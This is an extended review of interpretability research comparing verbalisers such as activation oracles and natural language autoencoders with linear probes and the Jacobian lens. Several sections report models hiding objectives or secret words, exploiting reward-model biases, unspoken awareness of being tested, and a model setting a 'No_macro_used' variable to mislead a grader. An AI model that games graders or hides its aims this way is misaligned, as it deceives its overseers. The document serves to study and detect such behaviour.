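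Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' edits are the main evidence that descriptions capture more than identity. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time, and changing "reward" to "penalty" made Claude more likely to give the odd number the user had requested. Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits connect the activations to the output, but reply that this evidence came from steering, not from the reconstruction score. They also argue that the second edit doesn't show that Claude believed even numbers would earn a reward. The activation might instead represent the instruction itself or a tendency towards a certain answer, and the same edit could affect any of these.

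In another case, a separate method supported a description's claim about how the model reached its answer. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that earlier answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while Claude read the problem, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's "ends in 92". This is one example from a set of case studies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often descriptions made false claims about the text, but did not measure this for claims about the model's reasoning.

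Such confirmation is hardest to get for beliefs and hidden aims. NLA descriptions mentioned being tested more often on evaluation transcripts than on ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Steering Claude towards or away from a representation of being tested had the expected effect. Šekrst and Geld argue that these results show only that some internal state differs between the conditions. That state could represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark, and the verbaliser might still describe it as a belief about being tested. The repeated-claim check doesn't rule out this error, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues validated it on claims about the text, and a verbaliser that consistently misdescribes a state will repeat the mistake at every token.

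Šekrst and Geld propose checking the explanatory part of a description separately. A researcher would change only that part and compare the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. If they are the same, the score provides no support for the explanation, and the researcher should label it unverified. If they differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. This tests individual claims, but as with any steering vector, outperforming random directions would not be enough. In the example about bad news, the edit should change how gently the model delivers the news, and do so more than an edit that only adds or removes words such as "sorry".

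## What can be decoded but not put into words?

Besides inventing details, a description can leave out something that the activation holds. Whether a concept appears in a description depends on more than its being in the activation, so it helps to separate three properties:

- A concept is present if some function of the activation recovers it, however complicated the function.
- It is linearly decodable if a dot product with a fixed vector recovers it.
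- It is verbalisable if the model, or a verbaliser that reads the activation, can put it into words.

Any concept that can be linearly decoded from an activation is present in it, but a verbaliser, a method that describes activations in words, may be unable to express that concept. Some concepts could also be put into words without being linearly decodable, such as the feature "the signs agree". Whether a concept can be put into words also depends on the verbaliser, because one may produce a description of the concept when another does not.

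### Oracles that stop naming a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a case in which a probe succeeds and a verbaliser fails. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to keep a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). Cooperative copies gave clues without saying the word, and strict copies refused to reveal it. The researchers then trained a separate activation oracle on each copy's activations and a base oracle on the original model's activations, using the same training questions for all of them.

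The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the secret word of a cooperative model fine-tuned only on the word game. These rates help show whether an oracle is best at reading the model it trained on.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

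Training an oracle on any word-hiding model made it worse, most of all on the word that model hid. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the opposite. With strict models, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

The information still reached the oracle. A linear probe on one of its late layers identified the secret word far more often than the 20% expected by chance, while the logit lens often ranked the word poorly at the same layer. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability, but undoing it in the early layers did not. The experiments don't establish why training has this effect. The secret word may leave a trace in nearly all of the model's activations, while the training questions are about other things.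 Any answer that the trace pushed towards "leaf" during training would then be wrong, so the oracle would learn to ignore the trace.

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained probes on the activations of the word-hiding models, with nearly perfect accuracy, but they warn against overinterpreting this. The training and test data both included activations from the same fine-tuned models, so a probe could succeed by identifying the model instead of the word. High accuracy on unrelated prompts shows that each model's activations contain a stable pattern that correlates with its word, but not that the model uses the word on those prompts. The base oracle's result is better evidence that the activations identify the word, because the oracle named it without being trained on any of these models.

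The study covers one base model and five words, but it is a reason not to audit a fine-tuned model using only an oracle trained on that model's activations.

### The Jacobian lens

An oracle's silence may reflect its own training, so it doesn't show what the target model could say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure this more directly. Their Jacobian lens estimates how an activation would affect the words the model produces, now or later. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which gives the change in each coordinate of one vector for a small change in each coordinate of another. For layer ℓ, they compute

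J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at position t, and h_final,t′ is the last-layer activation at the same position or a later one, t′. E is the average over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text. The lens then uses this matrix in place of all the layers that follow:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

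Averaging across texts separates the words a model could use for a concept from the concept's effects in one particular text. Suppose an activation represents France. A small push along its direction might mainly raise the score of "Paris" in a question about capitals and the score of "euro" in a question about money. If the same push also raises the score of "France" across a wide range of texts, the average keeps that effect and dilutes the others.

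Since the softmax and the rescaling don't change the order of the scores, each token's rank depends on the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector for that token. The lens is in effect a large set of linear probes, one for each token, that needs no labelled examples. So it is linear even though it outputs words, and it shares the limits of other linear methods. Suppose the score of "yes" depends on the product h₁h₂, so that the model outputs "yes" when the signs agree. The derivatives of the product are (h₂, h₁), and they average to (0, 0) over the four activations (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The lens then has no vector for this feature, even though the model expresses it in its output.

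The lens often shows steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time.

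### How much lies outside the J-space

There are more tokens than dimensions, so the lens vectors can combine to build any activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points one can build from only a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. Suppose activations have two dimensions, the lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the limit is one vector. The J-space then consists of four rays from the origin. It contains (3, 0) but not (2, 1), which splits into a J-space component (2, 0) and a remainder (0, 1). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the J-space is not a linear subspace and that it uses the same neurons as everything else in the model.

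Several measurements suggest that most of what the model represents lies outside this set:

- The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, beyond what the same number of random vectors would explain.
- At most about 15% of SAE features align with a small number of lens vectors, after excluding features that only promote the next token. Many of the others track syntax or formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.
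- When the researchers made a vector for a concept by asking the model about it, the J-space component typically held 6–7% of that vector's variance.

This small component had most of the effect on what the model said. In one test, Claude was asked to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space components of two concept vectors put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders at equal strength. This is partly because the researchers chose the lens vectors by their effect on output. Their test on two-step questions is less circular because the swapped concept is not the answer. In that test, swapping the J-space component changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder.

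Suppressing the J-space meant removing the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Claude still wrote fluently, classified sentiment, found answers in a passage and did well on multiple-choice questions. With the strongest suppression, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

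The same information can be inside or outside the J-space depending on the task. A linear probe can recover the number of characters on a line very accurately, as the earlier study of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku found. In Sonnet 4.5, no such number appeared in the lens while the model was continuing a passage with fixed-width lines. When a user asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed that answer to "65" but did not affect where the model broke lines.

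In a related experiment, the lens and a probe responded independently. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python. This raised "python" in the lens but hardly affected a difference-of-means probe for Python from which they had removed the J-space component. Conversely, real past-tense sentences strongly activated a similar probe for tense, while "past" ranked low in the lens.

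In the same collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda reports a partial replication on Qwen3.6 27B. The experiments on multilingual prompts worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimental error or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so those results don't show that the model used a separate step. Nanda accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but thinks the lens only roughly approximates it and probably misses some concepts and wrongly flags others.

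### How a concept becomes visible to the lens

The line-length experiment doesn't show what brings a number into the J-space when someone asks for it. The number might already be at the relevant position, with a gate that controls whether it enters. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) tested this idea with prompts that contain a passage in one of twenty languages and a table that assigns letters to four languages, including the passage's. Each prompt ends with a question about which language the passage is in, which letter that language has, or whether the passage contains a question mark.

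In Qwen3.6 27B, the language's name ranked about nine percentile points higher in the lens for the letter question, which depended on the language, than for the punctuation question, which didn't. Accuracy was 94% on both. A single linear probe recovered the language in every condition, even when the question didn't depend on it. The probe's accuracy was about 58% for the punctuation question and 81% for the question about the language, compared with 9% after shuffling the labels.

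Mazaheri then copied activations from the end of one prompt into a prompt with a passage in another language, and checked which language the lens showed a few layers later. Copying at layer 39 of 64 had at least 17 times the effect of copying at any layer below the middle ones. The attention output alone produced 85% of that effect, and no MLP output tested in the middle layers contributed. With the punctuation question, the advantage of layer 39 was about 4-fold instead of 30-fold. Attention seems to bring information about the language to the final position in the middle layers, and to bring more when the task requires it.

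This result depends on the measure, because the peak nearly disappears on a percentile scale, which barely distinguishes rank 1 from rank 25. Mazaheri also doesn't rule out a gate that controls how much attention moves. Another result shows that a concept's visibility in the lens is a poor measure of how much the model uses it. Copying only the attention output shifted the lens almost as much as copying the whole activation, but produced the predicted wrong letter in 1 of 80 cases, compared with 29 for the whole activation.

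### Concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens has vectors for "black" and "hole" but none for "black hole". Adding the two vectors would give the same result for "black hole" and "hole black". Because the lens only has vectors for single tokens, its results also depend on the tokeniser. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda and two colleagues found these tokens in the lens's output when the model processed ambiguous sentences. The lens might have missed this concept if the vocabulary had been English.

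Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues propose a template lens for longer words. For each word w on a list, Claude writes passages that lead up to the word without using it. The word's vector is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is the average activation at the end of these passages, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over the passages for all the words. Apart from the small term λI, which keeps the inverse stable, this is a covariance-corrected difference of means. It is related to the Jacobian lens through Stein's lemma, which holds when activations h follow a bell curve:

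E[∇g(h)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(h)(h − μ)].

If g(h) is the probability that the model says w next, the left side is an average derivative, similar to the one the Jacobian lens computes. The right side is a multiple of Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ), where μ_w is the average activation weighted by that probability. Under these ideal conditions, derivative-based and average-based methods would find the same direction. Real activations don't follow a bell curve, though, and the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

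*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, which generates candidate concepts with the model instead of taking them from a fixed list. It takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens, such as "black", and has the model complete them into candidate concepts using the original prompt. It then puts each candidate into a standard text, "Remember the following concept in your mind", followed by an unrelated fact. The candidate's vector is the average activation over that fact, minus what is common to all candidates. Concept Lens ranks the candidates by comparing their vectors with the activation under study.

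The researchers tested five models on 2,400 prompts that each imply an unstated concept several tokens long. The concept ranked in the top ten in 36.6% of cases with the Jacobian lens, compared with 21.7% with the template lens. R-lens, a variant designed for earlier layers, raised this to 54.5%. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, the success rate was at least 80% in every model, so the main difficulty is proposing it. The model has the prompt as input when it generates candidates, so some of them could come from the text, but their ranking does depend on the activation. Replacing one concept's vector with another's moved the answer for the new concept into the top ten in 28–61% of cases, compared with less than 5% for random directions.

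Even a list of the right phrases doesn't show how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about spiders or from a story in which eight people run from a spider.

### Information without words

A model might also use information that no phrase expresses well. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that language models tend to use representations that can be put into words because the models can act only by producing tokens. If so, a model that also generates images might keep some of its intermediate results in a visual form. Nanda similarly raises the possibility that if models are trained to reason in vectors instead of text, their representations could become less like human language. A harmful behaviour could also become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as line breaking does.

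These possibilities remain speculative. A failed description doesn't prove that information is inexpressible, because the vocabulary may lack a token for the concept or the verbaliser may have learned to ignore it, as Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles did. But a description of limited length can't capture every detail of an activation. With GPT-2's vocabulary, 500 tokens can carry at most about 7,800 bits, whereas an activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits. Some different activations must therefore share a description, though the differences between them may not affect the model's behaviour.

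Geometry is a clearer example of what descriptions omit. A verbaliser could correctly describe seven activations as Monday to Sunday without revealing that they lie on a circle, because the circle is a relation among the activations and each description covers only one. The descriptions would be equally correct if the days lay along seven perpendicular directions. A ranked list can hint at the geometry. When Sonnet 4.5 silently counted a 40-character line, the lens listed "forty" along with 39, 41 and 43, which suggests that nearby counts have similar activations. The list doesn't show that the counts follow a curve through several dimensions. Researchers can find that curve only by comparing the activations themselves.

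## What does each kind of method find on the same task?

A verbaliser can find something that a linear method missed even if the model stores it along a direction. It may have any of three advantages:

- open-ended search: nobody has to name the concept in advance, whereas a linear probe for "the user speaks Russian" exists only if someone thought to train it;
- combination: a sentence can relate several concepts, as in "the user writes in English but is Russian", where separate probes would show only that both languages are relevant;
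- nonlinear reading: the verbaliser can recover a feature that no linear probe can read, such as whether two coordinates have the same sign.

Only nonlinear reading is relevant to the linear representation hypothesis. Open-ended search doesn't require a verbaliser, since SAEs and the Jacobian lens also return concepts that researchers didn't specify in advance. An October 2026 update from Anthropic describes an improved Jacobian lens, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. The result is still a single matrix per layer. In the researchers' tests, the J++ lens showed the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier lenses.

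### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs and SAEs on a model organism, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as chocolate in recipes and answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor who found the model's odd habits still had to discover that it knew it was exploiting errors in reward models.

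In an earlier study, automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their NLA and SAE only on general text, at the same layer. Their auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the model and use different sets of tools. With the NLA, the agent could find the root cause without searching the training data, but the SAE did not reliably help in any configuration. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of the response that mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

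Earlier researchers had found an SAE feature for reward-model bias at about this layer, so the concept probably has a direction there, though an SAE trained on general text doesn't learn it. The result therefore doesn't show that the NLA read something encoded nonlinearly. The NLA's advantages were that it could search open-endedly and combine concepts, as it did when its descriptions linked the chocolate to reward models. It also had a head start because it began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the invented study.

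The advantage was also limited. Descriptions from an NLA trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not reward models. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. When agents could search only the pretraining text, they often found the invented study almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA did not help. The researchers had also revised the grading rule to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which favours tools that provide it.

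### Explaining strange behaviour

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language early and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples.

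This is a good example of open-ended search, because nobody would have had a reason to train a probe for "the user is really Russian". A linear probe might well detect this once someone suspects it, but the study doesn't include one.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, question how much the NLA contributed even to the search. They described four behaviours from the NLA study, without their causes, to two models. The models' training data predated the study, so they could not have memorised the answers. Each model listed its five most likely explanations, ten times per behaviour. The table shows how many of the ten lists had the NLA study's cause first, and how many had it in the top three.

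| Behaviour | Cause reported in the NLA study | Opus 4.1: first / top three | Opus 4.5: first / top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the wrong language | Prompts translated, answers not | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Ignores a tool's wrong result | Had already worked out the answer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyme | Chose the rhyming word in advance | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
| Repeats a wrong answer after reasoning to the right one | Memorised the problem with a wrong answer | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

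The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the guesses easier. A list of guesses doesn't show which one is right, but the early references to Russian narrowed the search. Karvonen and colleagues agree that open-ended tools are useful for scanning many transcripts when nobody knows which behaviour needs explaining.

In one example from its training, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, although the model's output contained no such reasoning. Separate detectors for "grader" and "deception" would not reveal that the variable was meant to deceive the grader, though nobody can check that intention directly.

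### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to find out how often Opus 4.6 represented a task as a test without saying so. They generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test or benchmark. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never said it might be in a test.

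The 5% threshold is based on 50 ordinary coding transcripts, of which two (4%) met the standard. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate for this kind of use could plausibly be between 0.5% and 14%. Counting a transcript as aware because of one description also magnifies small error rates. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. Some of the descriptions that counted only named a benchmark's format, which is weaker evidence that the model believed it was being tested.

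In a scenario that tempts Opus to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model voiced it, partly because the random tokens rarely fell near the relevant words. Even descriptions of tokens next to those words did not mention a test.

To check the NLA measure, the researchers made steering vectors by subtracting the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested. They added or subtracted these vectors at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical activation's length. Adding them raised the measure and subtracting them lowered it in all six evaluations, including two question-answering benchmarks on which the model never mentioned being tested.

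The check is evidence that the NLA is sensitive to the concept, but it used an ordinary difference vector. If adding one vector makes the model more aware of being tested, a linear probe might also detect that awareness, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. They steered at every layer, including the one the NLA describes, so the descriptions may partly reflect the vector they added. The result shows that NLAs can detect unspoken content, but it doesn't show that this content is nonlinear.

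### Secret words and latent knowledge

Karvonen and colleagues' original study of activation oracles compared them with other tools on models that keep secrets. In the Taboo task, each of 20 fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another task, a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B follows an encoded instruction hidden in the prompt. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle needed only one question, whereas the earlier methods used pipelines tuned for each task. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did at least as well as the best method that had no access to activations.

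The Taboo result looks like the best evidence for nonlinear reading, because the best earlier method on that task used the logit lens, which also searches without a named concept, and a one-word answer doesn't require combining several pieces of information. But the logit lens can be inaccurate at middle layers, so another linear map might have done as well. Bersia and Gaintseva's linear probes identified secret words almost perfectly in similar models, though the probes may have detected which model it was instead of the word.

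NLAs do not seem to recover secret words by reconstructing the input text (text inversion). In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs trained on four models to copies of those models, each with a secret word. The copies processed identical text that contained none of the words. A copy's own word appeared in the descriptions of 12–25% of token positions, and another copy's word in at most 2.8%. The difference must come from the activations, but they could encode the secret word linearly.

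The oracle study also tested models fine-tuned on facts about 100 invented people, with only a person's name in the prompt. For the open models, oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained verbalisers. Karvonen and colleagues could not fit a linear probe for comparison because often only three to five people shared an attribute such as a favourite food. Other researchers fitted probes on a related dataset and reached 25%, but the two results are not directly comparable because the data differ.

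The latent-knowledge test by Bazzani and Mossing also lacks a linear baseline. In this test, Qwen3 8B identified facts about writers more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text. The test has 849 essays labelled by native language, 996 book excerpts labelled by period, and 901 blog posts labelled by the author's age. These labels would be enough to fit linear probes to the same activations. The result shows that a verbaliser can report information that the model fails to state when asked. Without probes, it doesn't show whether that information lies along a direction.

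### When the concept is known in advance

If researchers already have a yes/no question and labelled examples, open-ended search and combination no longer matter, so a verbaliser can beat a linear probe only by reading nonlinear information or using its own knowledge. Bauer and colleagues trained activation oracles on several narrow tasks of this kind, which Ivanova and colleagues had published in March 2026 as hard tests for methods that interpret a model's reasoning. The oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly outperformed them.

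This is the most direct comparison available, and it somewhat favours the linear hypothesis. An oracle has many nonlinear layers, so it should do better than a linear probe if the activations contain useful information that only a nonlinear method can read. But Bauer and colleagues describe the result briefly and without figures, and an oracle may fail to learn a nonlinear code even if there is one. The tasks also weren't specifically chosen to be ones where linear probes fail.

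In *Patchscopes*, untrained verbalisation beat trained probes on half of the attribute tasks. This is only an apparent exception, because the verbaliser could supply facts such as a country's capital from its own weights. Its advantage may have come from that knowledge rather than from reading the activations nonlinearly.

### Predicting what an edit will change

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict how the model would behave if the prompt changed. The second study by Karvonen and colleagues tests this with a pipeline called CHIVE, which samples responses to real user prompts, looks for unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from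 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the pipeline renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the error.

Claude Opus 4.8 then received the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The test used edits with clear results, which had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Opus predicted either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

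None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across tools and settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar for Qwen3 8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 optimised the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but the tools still did not help.

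The tools' outputs changed some predictions, but the useful and misleading changes roughly cancelled out. The outputs almost always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour. Sentences can combine concepts to express a causal relation, but NLA descriptions explicitly stated that the edited part caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. NLA training rewards a description for identifying one activation from one prompt, so it does little to encourage descriptions of what would happen with another prompt.

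Bazzani and Mossing found similar limits when they tested whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They gave Qwen3 8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. A language model used NLA descriptions to judge whether the square had caused Qwen's error. Its accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and supplying the NLA with activations from more layers and positions did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what Qwen would do in other circumstances.

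The CHIVE result doesn't favour linear methods either, since the SAE and both verbalisers failed. The researchers excluded steering and patching because using them would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Some outcomes may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

A plausible explanation for the contrast with the secret-keeping models is that fine-tuning a model to hide a word such as "moon" can make that word appear in descriptions of unrelated texts, where an auditor only has to notice that it doesn't belong. In ordinary use, the cause of a behaviour is usually somewhere in the prompt, where both the tools and a careful reader can detect it. The hard part is working out which of many visible details mattered.

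### How the test model was trained

Even among models with implanted habits, the results depend on how researchers implanted them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models based on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, each to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often. They trained another 96 models to imitate the answers of either the first group or models that had only been prompted to show the habit.

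With activation oracles, an investigator identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in imitators of such models. The training of the original model mattered too:

| How the imitated model learned the habit | Habit identified in its imitators |
|---|---|
| From example conversations | 28.9% |
| From documents about the habit | 21.7% |
| From pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

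For OLMo, the researchers also inserted the habit into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice. The habit was then usually harder to find with oracles and steering than when it was trained in by the standard methods, but the logit lens results for the Italian food habit were an exception. The ranking of training methods changed between habits, base models and interpretability tools. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so random variation in training doesn't explain these results.

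Model organisms can therefore favour one tool over another by accident. The audit of the reward-model organism and the Taboo comparison each used only one way of implanting a secret, and the tools might rank differently with another. Szablewski and colleagues also found that tools generally worked better when they could compare the altered model with the original, but this comparison is often impossible for a real model.

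### Putting difference vectors into words

Linear methods and verbalisers can also work together. In Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, the researchers computed a vector by addition and subtraction, then used an NLA to describe it. They began with word analogies. For "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan", the vector is

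h(France) + h(Tokyo) − h(Paris),

where h is the activation at each word. Across about 30,000 analogies and four models, 80–87% of the descriptions mentioned the target word, here "Japan". They almost never mentioned the subtracted word, "Paris".

Even when descriptions of the activation for "Tokyo" alone never mentioned the target, 77–82% of descriptions of the combined vector did, so the target's association with that word is unlikely to explain the result. This supports the claim that concepts add up in activations, using evidence from a nonlinear method. However, these controls cannot rule out that the verbaliser identified the parts of the analogy and completed it using what it learned in training.

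Blasi Núñez and colleagues then subtracted an original model's activation from a fine-tuned model's activation for the same text:

Δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original.

The subtraction removes much of what the text contributes to both activations and leaves what fine-tuning changed. For most Taboo models, descriptions of Δ included the secret word. This happened most reliably at positions before the user's message, so the auditor doesn't need to find the right question. Further training on difference vectors raised the share of descriptions with the secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% for new Taboo models based on Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for those based on Gemma 3 12B.

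In a harder test, an automated auditor had to discover what harmful advice three copies of Qwen2.5 7B had learned to give. The table shows grades on a scale of 1 to 5, averaged over five attempts. The activation difference lens combines the logit lens, steering with Δ, and inserting Δ into a prompt as *Patchscopes* does, so it is partly a verbaliser itself.

| Training advice | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions to the model only |
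|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA did worst of the three tools on average, partly because its descriptions usually opened with the text's genre and format. The auditor treated these recurring labels as the main finding and missed brief mentions of the subject of the advice. In the earlier oracle study, activation oracles tied with the activation difference lens on similar models, but the oracles needed no tuning, while the lens took about 100 trial runs to tune its steering strength.

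Averaging is another linear step that can help a verbaliser. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3 8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where the model invented a result without admitting it. NLA descriptions were more likely to reveal this when the researchers averaged the activations over the invented passage, because the average keeps what the activations share. Averaging made the secret word harder to find in Taboo models, because the word was most visible at the start of the assistant's turn.

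Methods that need little compute can also choose which activations to describe. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick positions using only the structure of the conversation, such as who is speaking and where a turn begins. On three of four datasets, describing only the top 5% of positions kept 95.8% of the success rate achieved by describing all of them.

Bazzani and Mossing write that researchers commonly use NLAs to audit models before release, and both of their examples are Claude models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to research that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's priorities include finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down.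 Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and Lindsey argues that such changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

### A test of nonlinear reading

Nobody appears to have compared a verbaliser with a linear probe on a feature that linear probes are known to miss in a language model. Such a test would need to show that the activation contains the feature, that the model uses it, and that the verbaliser can't get the answer from the text or its own knowledge. It could work as follows:

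1. Fine-tune a language model on facts about several hundred invented people, each of whom drinks either tea or coffee, assigned at random. The test prompts contain only a name, so the text doesn't reveal the drink.
2. During this training, repeatedly fit linear probes for the drink at one layer, and penalise the model when they succeed. Continue to reward it for answering questions about the drink correctly.
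3. Fit new probes on some of the people and test them on the others. The linear probe should be right about half the time, and a small nonlinear probe should do much better.
4. Copy the activation for a tea drinker into a coffee drinker's prompt, and check that the model's answer changes.
5. Train an activation oracle on the same labelled people as the probes, and test it on the others.

The third step also guards against a false positive if the model stores only each person's identity at this layer and looks up the drink later. A nonlinear probe could then memorise the drinks of the people it was fitted on, but it would do no better than chance on the others.

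If the oracle did well on the new people, that would show that a verbaliser can read a code that a linear probe cannot. If it failed while the small nonlinear probe succeeded, the verbaliser would be at fault, since the information was available in the activations. Researchers could also give the activations to an NLA that had never been trained on the drinks, to see whether its descriptions mention the drinks without being asked about them.

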